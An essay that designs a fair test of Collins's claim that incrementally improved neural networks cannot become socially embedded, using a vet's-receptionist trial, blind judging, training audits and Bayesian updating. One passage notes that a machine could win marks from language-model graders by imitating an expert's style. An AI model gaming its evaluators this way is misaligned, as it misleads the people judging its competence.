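The fluency claim doesn't mention technique, so a machine built by any method could refute it. A machine could pass a severe test without being embedded, even if embedding means performing as members of society do. Suppose a model stops learning on the day of its release and passes a week of expert questioning in May. By the following May, people have new jokes, worries and words. The model can't learn them, and it already lacked the ability to keep up with such changes when it passed the test.

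Strictly, the fluency claim is about a computer that is fluent, passes a severe test and has full human-like intelligence, so a defender could say that our model meets only the first two conditions. Collins can't easily use this defence, because he argued in 2021 that to demonstrate fluency in a language is to demonstrate what counts as intelligence.

Continued failure proves nothing, but it can support the embedding claim if the attempts are varied and people have tried hard.

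### Agreeing the terms

In a fair test, both sides would sign a document before anyone chooses a machine. The document would set a starting date and define which steps count as incremental. September 2018 suits Collins's original claim, and critics who are talking about today's techniques can add a second date. The best choice for defining incremental steps is the core rule, which requires a many-layered network trained by gradient descent and allows ordinary software as an accessory.

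The signatories also have to decide what "embedded" means. Defining it by performance fits Collins's Level III best, provided that performance includes taking up new understandings as they arise. They should then write down what counts as a pass, how long the trial lasts and who judges it.

The developer hands over the machine at this point and makes no further changes. The machine may keep learning during the trial, by whatever method the developer has declared. If an engineer corrects it, that counts as help from a person.

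### Six months at the vet's

The machine then joins a group of people and stays for months. The choice of group matters, because some collections of people share nothing that a newcomer would need to learn. Collins calls such a collection a set, as distinct from a group. People who wear shoelaces are a set, and anybody could pass as one of them by lying. Members of a group share tacit understandings, so it is much harder to pass as one when another member is asking the questions.

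The claim could be tested by having the machine work as a receptionist at a veterinary practice, by telephone and text message. When Mrs Pryce rings to say that her dog is "a little under the weather", the experienced staff find her an appointment at once, because she never makes a fuss. When Mr Lloyd reports an emergency, they first ask about the symptoms, because he has called a sneeze an emergency before. Nobody has written this down, but a newcomer learns it within a few months.

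For comparison, two human newcomers should start in the same job on the same day and also work by telephone and message, so that the staff can't identify the machine by its physical absence. However, the newcomers will learn less remotely than they would in the building, which makes them easier for the machine to match. A third human newcomer who works on the premises would show how much difference this makes.

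The staff and clients agree beforehand that some of the new receptionists may be machines, and learn which ones only at the end. They will probably guess before then, so the researchers should record their guesses. A vet checks any advice about treatment, whether a person or a machine gave it.

Success in one practice would not show that a machine is *fully* embedded, because a member of society can learn the ways of many groups. The researchers should therefore draw perhaps six groups by lot from a long list, after the developer has handed over the machine. They might get a choir, a parish council and a surveyors' office in Lagos. Some groups should be outside the West, because Collins wants a machine that can absorb non-Western cultures as readily as Western ones. All should be groups in which newcomers usually become competent within six months, because in a field like gravitational-wave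 physics the newcomers would fail along with the machine.

### Questions that nobody has published

Every month, members of each group write questions about recent events there. For example, Mrs Pryce has left a message asking whether it is worth bringing the dog in, and the candidate has to say what to do. The answer can't be in the training data, because it depends on things the group learned only recently. The writers keep the questions secret until the candidates answer them.

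The questions should also have answers that change with the situation. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which can be the same movement every time, with a greeting. Someone who repeats one greeting in every situation may seem to be joking, hostile or mad. If the right answers never changed, the test would measure only whether the machine had memorised them.

The judges should be people who know the group well but have not worked with the candidates. They might be staff recently retired from the practice, with notes on what has happened since. They mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The researchers should mix in answers from long-serving staff and from outsiders who have never dealt with the practice. If the outsiders do as well as the staff, the questions don't depend on membership, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim.

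Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence against having a language model do the marking, although it would be cheaper. Language models give higher marks to longer answers, and citations and neat formatting can raise the mark even when the content is wrong. A machine could therefore gain marks by writing in the style of an expert.

The researchers also need access to the machine without having to please its makers. Collins reports that when Marcus and Davis wanted to test GPT-3, the company refused, and they had to get in through a "back door".

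### Counting the repairs

Exam answers don't show which side repairs ordinary conversation, so the researchers keep every message and a transcript of every call, and count each side's repairs.

The staff can't do this counting, because people repair one another's remarks without noticing. They may also defer to a machine when they should correct it. Baum points out that psychologists already study this habit, which they call automation bias. Independent readers should therefore do the counting from the transcripts and include mistakes that everyone let pass.

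The trial should compare rates of correction over its whole length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have to correct the human newcomers in 12 out of 100 conversations in the first month and 2 in the sixth, but have to correct the machine in 4 out of 100 in both months. The machine needs a third as much correction as the newcomers in the first month but twice as much in the sixth, and it has learned nothing about the practice. A short trial would favour the machine only because it started with a lower rate.

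The machine does not have to be perfect, but the two sides may disagree about mistakes that no person would make. Collins expects that a machine which can absorb cultures as people do will fail in human-like ways. Rapaport, writing about driverless cars, accepts that they may have new kinds of accident but cares whether they have fewer serious accidents in total. His approach suits Level III better because Level III allows any mechanism. The researchers could weight each mistake by the trouble it causes other people. Booking a goldfish in for a walk would then count for more if it took a morning to sort out than if everyone laughed and moved on.

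### Where did the machine come from?

Meanwhile, the developer gives an auditor the training code, a list of the data and a record of each important change since the starting date. The auditor decides whether each step in building the machine meets the agreed rule, and can repeat a small part of the training to check that the records are genuine. To protect its secrets, the developer can insist that the auditor publish only the decisions, but it can't claim to have refuted Collins if it keeps the records from the auditor.

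The auditor should finish before anyone knows how the machine performed. Otherwise, knowing that a step worked might lead a critic to call it a breakthrough or an enthusiast to call it routine.

If the machine matches the newcomers and the auditor finds only permitted steps, the result still needs checking. Collins describes how gravitational-wave physicists detected a promising signal on 14 September 2015, then spent five months looking for every flaw they could reasonably imagine before announcing the discovery on 11 February 2016. He also praises high-energy physicists for setting up opposing groups within one project. A team of critics could likewise look for flaws in this trial, starting with the transcripts. A second trial in six new groups would show whether the result was luck.

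### Ways out for the critics

Even a successful trial would achieve little if people could explain away any result. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) describes a similar trap in the debate over whether to believe what AI systems say about their inner states. If developers train a system to claim or deny that it is conscious, a listener can attribute what it says to the training. Petruzella argues that we should worry about practices that seem designed to guarantee one answer regardless of the truth.

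After a machine had passed, a critic could protect the embedding claim by redefining embedding to require a childhood, a body or the right to vote. The signed document prevents this by fixing the meaning in advance. A critic who later decides that he chose the wrong reading can still make a new claim about childhoods, but he has to admit that the old one was false.

Collins has made it harder for himself than many critics have to change his standard after machines meet it. He described a demanding test in his 2018 book and said what result would persuade him. But when machines succeeded on Winograd schemas, he replied that they still fail on other problems, and that reply gives no way to decide how few remaining problems would make him wrong.

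The easier way for his defenders to avoid refutation is to relabel a successful step as a breakthrough, because he has never given a rule for what counts as incremental. If a machine passed, they could say that its makers must have found something fundamentally new, or it would not have passed. This would make the embedding claim true by definition. An auditor can prevent this by classifying every step before the result is known.

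A critic could also attribute a machine's every success to the human text it was trained on. In his 2024 article, Collins quotes Alan Blackwell's remark about image recognition that the performance "appears human because it is human!", since the people who labelled the pictures had supplied the judgement. But on Collins's account, people also draw most of what they know from the groups around them. The new receptionist knows about Mrs Pryce only because her colleagues do, and nobody therefore attributes her intelligence to them.

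Collins and Thorne see the difficulty and write that they are not engaging with the possible claim that increased understanding in people consists of exactly this. Until they do, the human origin of a machine's knowledge can't count against the machine. For the trial, both sides can agree to judge only whether the machine can acquire and use the knowledge, wherever it came from. The secret questions rule out answers copied from published discussion, and the ban on changes by the developer rules out answers added by hand.

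A critic whose prediction fails can admit it without humiliation, since others can excuse the mistake, as Collins excuses Dreyfus over chess. Even if the critic is excused, the prediction is still wrong.

### Ways out for the optimists

People who expect incremental progress to succeed can avoid refutation in similar ways, for example by calling any new method incremental. If a company produced an embedded machine by scanning a brain and copying it cell by cell, they might describe this as the natural next step after neural networks. The auditor would reject that description under the core rule, because the machine was not trained by gradient descent.

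The easiest way for an optimist to avoid being proved wrong is to ask for more time, so she has to name a date and, ideally, a limit on resources. She might predict that a machine will pass by the end of 2032 using no more than 100 times the computation of the largest training run of 2026. If none does, her prediction is false, but the embedding claim would still be unproved because a machine might pass in 2033.

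Optimists can also substitute an easier test, which Collins (2021) called shifting the goalposts. If both sides have agreed that only the full trial counts, a company's announcement that its machine impressed people at a conference won't affect the result.

Repeated attempts can also produce a false refutation. Suppose developers enter 20 machines, none of them embedded, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing because of luck or poor judging. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the developers publish only the success, it will look like a refutation. They should register every attempt before it starts, and any machine that passes should have to pass again in new groups. If luck in the second trial is independent of luck in the first, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes both trials falls to about 5 per cent.

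### Learning from partial evidence

The full trial would be slow and expensive, so most evidence will come from smaller trials. Suppose a machine spends six weeks in one group and needs no more correction than the newcomers. This doesn't refute the embedding claim, but it should make us less confident in it. We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much less.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that Nia is 80 per cent confident of the embedding claim. If the claim is true, she thinks, the machine has a 30 per cent chance of passing the six-week test, because a machine can get through six weeks without being fully embedded. If the claim is false, she puts the chance at 70 per cent. It isn't 100 per cent, partly because incremental progress might eventually produce an embedded machine even if this one falls short. If the machine passes, her confidence should be

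(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63

She still thinks Collins is probably right, but much less firmly than before. If the machine fails, the same calculation gives 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90.

Suppose she allows a 1 per cent chance that a machine passes the full trial by mistake if the claim is true, and a 50 per cent chance that this machine passes if the claim is false.

| Result | Nia's confidence in the embedding claim |
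|---|---|
| Before any test | 80% |
| The machine fails the six-week test | 90% |
| It passes the six-week test | 63% |
| It passes two independent six-week tests | 42% |
| It fails the full trial instead | 89% |
| It passes the full trial instead | 7% |

She would change her mind far more if a machine passed the full trial than if it failed. Failing the six-week test supports the claim slightly more than failing the full trial does, because she expected a machine on the right path to manage six weeks.

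The figure of 42 per cent depends on the two short tests being independent. If the second test took place at another vet's practice in the next street, she would expect the machine to pass again, so a second pass would tell her little. A choir would be a better setting for the second test.

Nia should write down her 30 and 70 per cent before the test. Otherwise, if the machine passed, she might persuade herself that she had expected it and leave her confidence at 80 per cent. She can't consistently expect both results to raise her confidence, because the average of her two possible later confidence levels, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must equal the 80 per cent she started with.

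An enthusiast who starts out only 20 per cent confident of the embedding claim, but agrees with Nia about the chances of passing, would drop to about 10 per cent after a pass. The two would still disagree, but both would be less confident of the claim than before.

### What would strengthen the claim?

The strongest support for the claim would be a proof that some invariant holds through every step the core rule permits. For example, suppose someone proved that any network of practical size trained by gradient descent must eventually lose old skills as fast as it gains new ones, whatever else engineers change. If they also proved that nothing that forgets this way can remain a member of society, incremental progress could not produce an embedded computer. Nobody has proved such a result, and engineers already have methods that reduce forgetting. Anyone who offers such a proof should check,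 as Guerzhoy did with ImageNet, that it doesn't also rule out something networks can already do.

Without a proof, the best support for the claim would be results on tests of embedding that levelled off short of a newcomer's while resources kept growing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine needs 8 more corrections per 100 conversations than a newcomer does. If each tenfold increase in computation reduces this excess from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1, the machine is approaching the newcomer's level. If the excess instead falls from 8 to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, each gain is still half the previous one, but the excess is approaching 2 rather than 0. The two patterns look similar after the first increase, and it takes several more to tell them apart, by which time computation has grown a thousandfold.

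The plateau would be stronger evidence if several laboratories reached it by different permitted methods, including training on speech and learning on the job. If they had all tried the same method, the plateau might only reflect the limits of that method. The researchers would also have to check that funding had not moved elsewhere, since a company that stops trying to build sociable machines will stop improving them. Even a convincing plateau would mainly support the forecast that nobody will succeed.

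The experiments on socialisation that Collins and Thorne hope for could be awkward for Collins. If a model trained in the order a child learns did far better at the vet's than one trained on the same material in random order, this would be good evidence for his theory of socialisation. But it would also make the embedding claim less likely, because the core rule permits such training.
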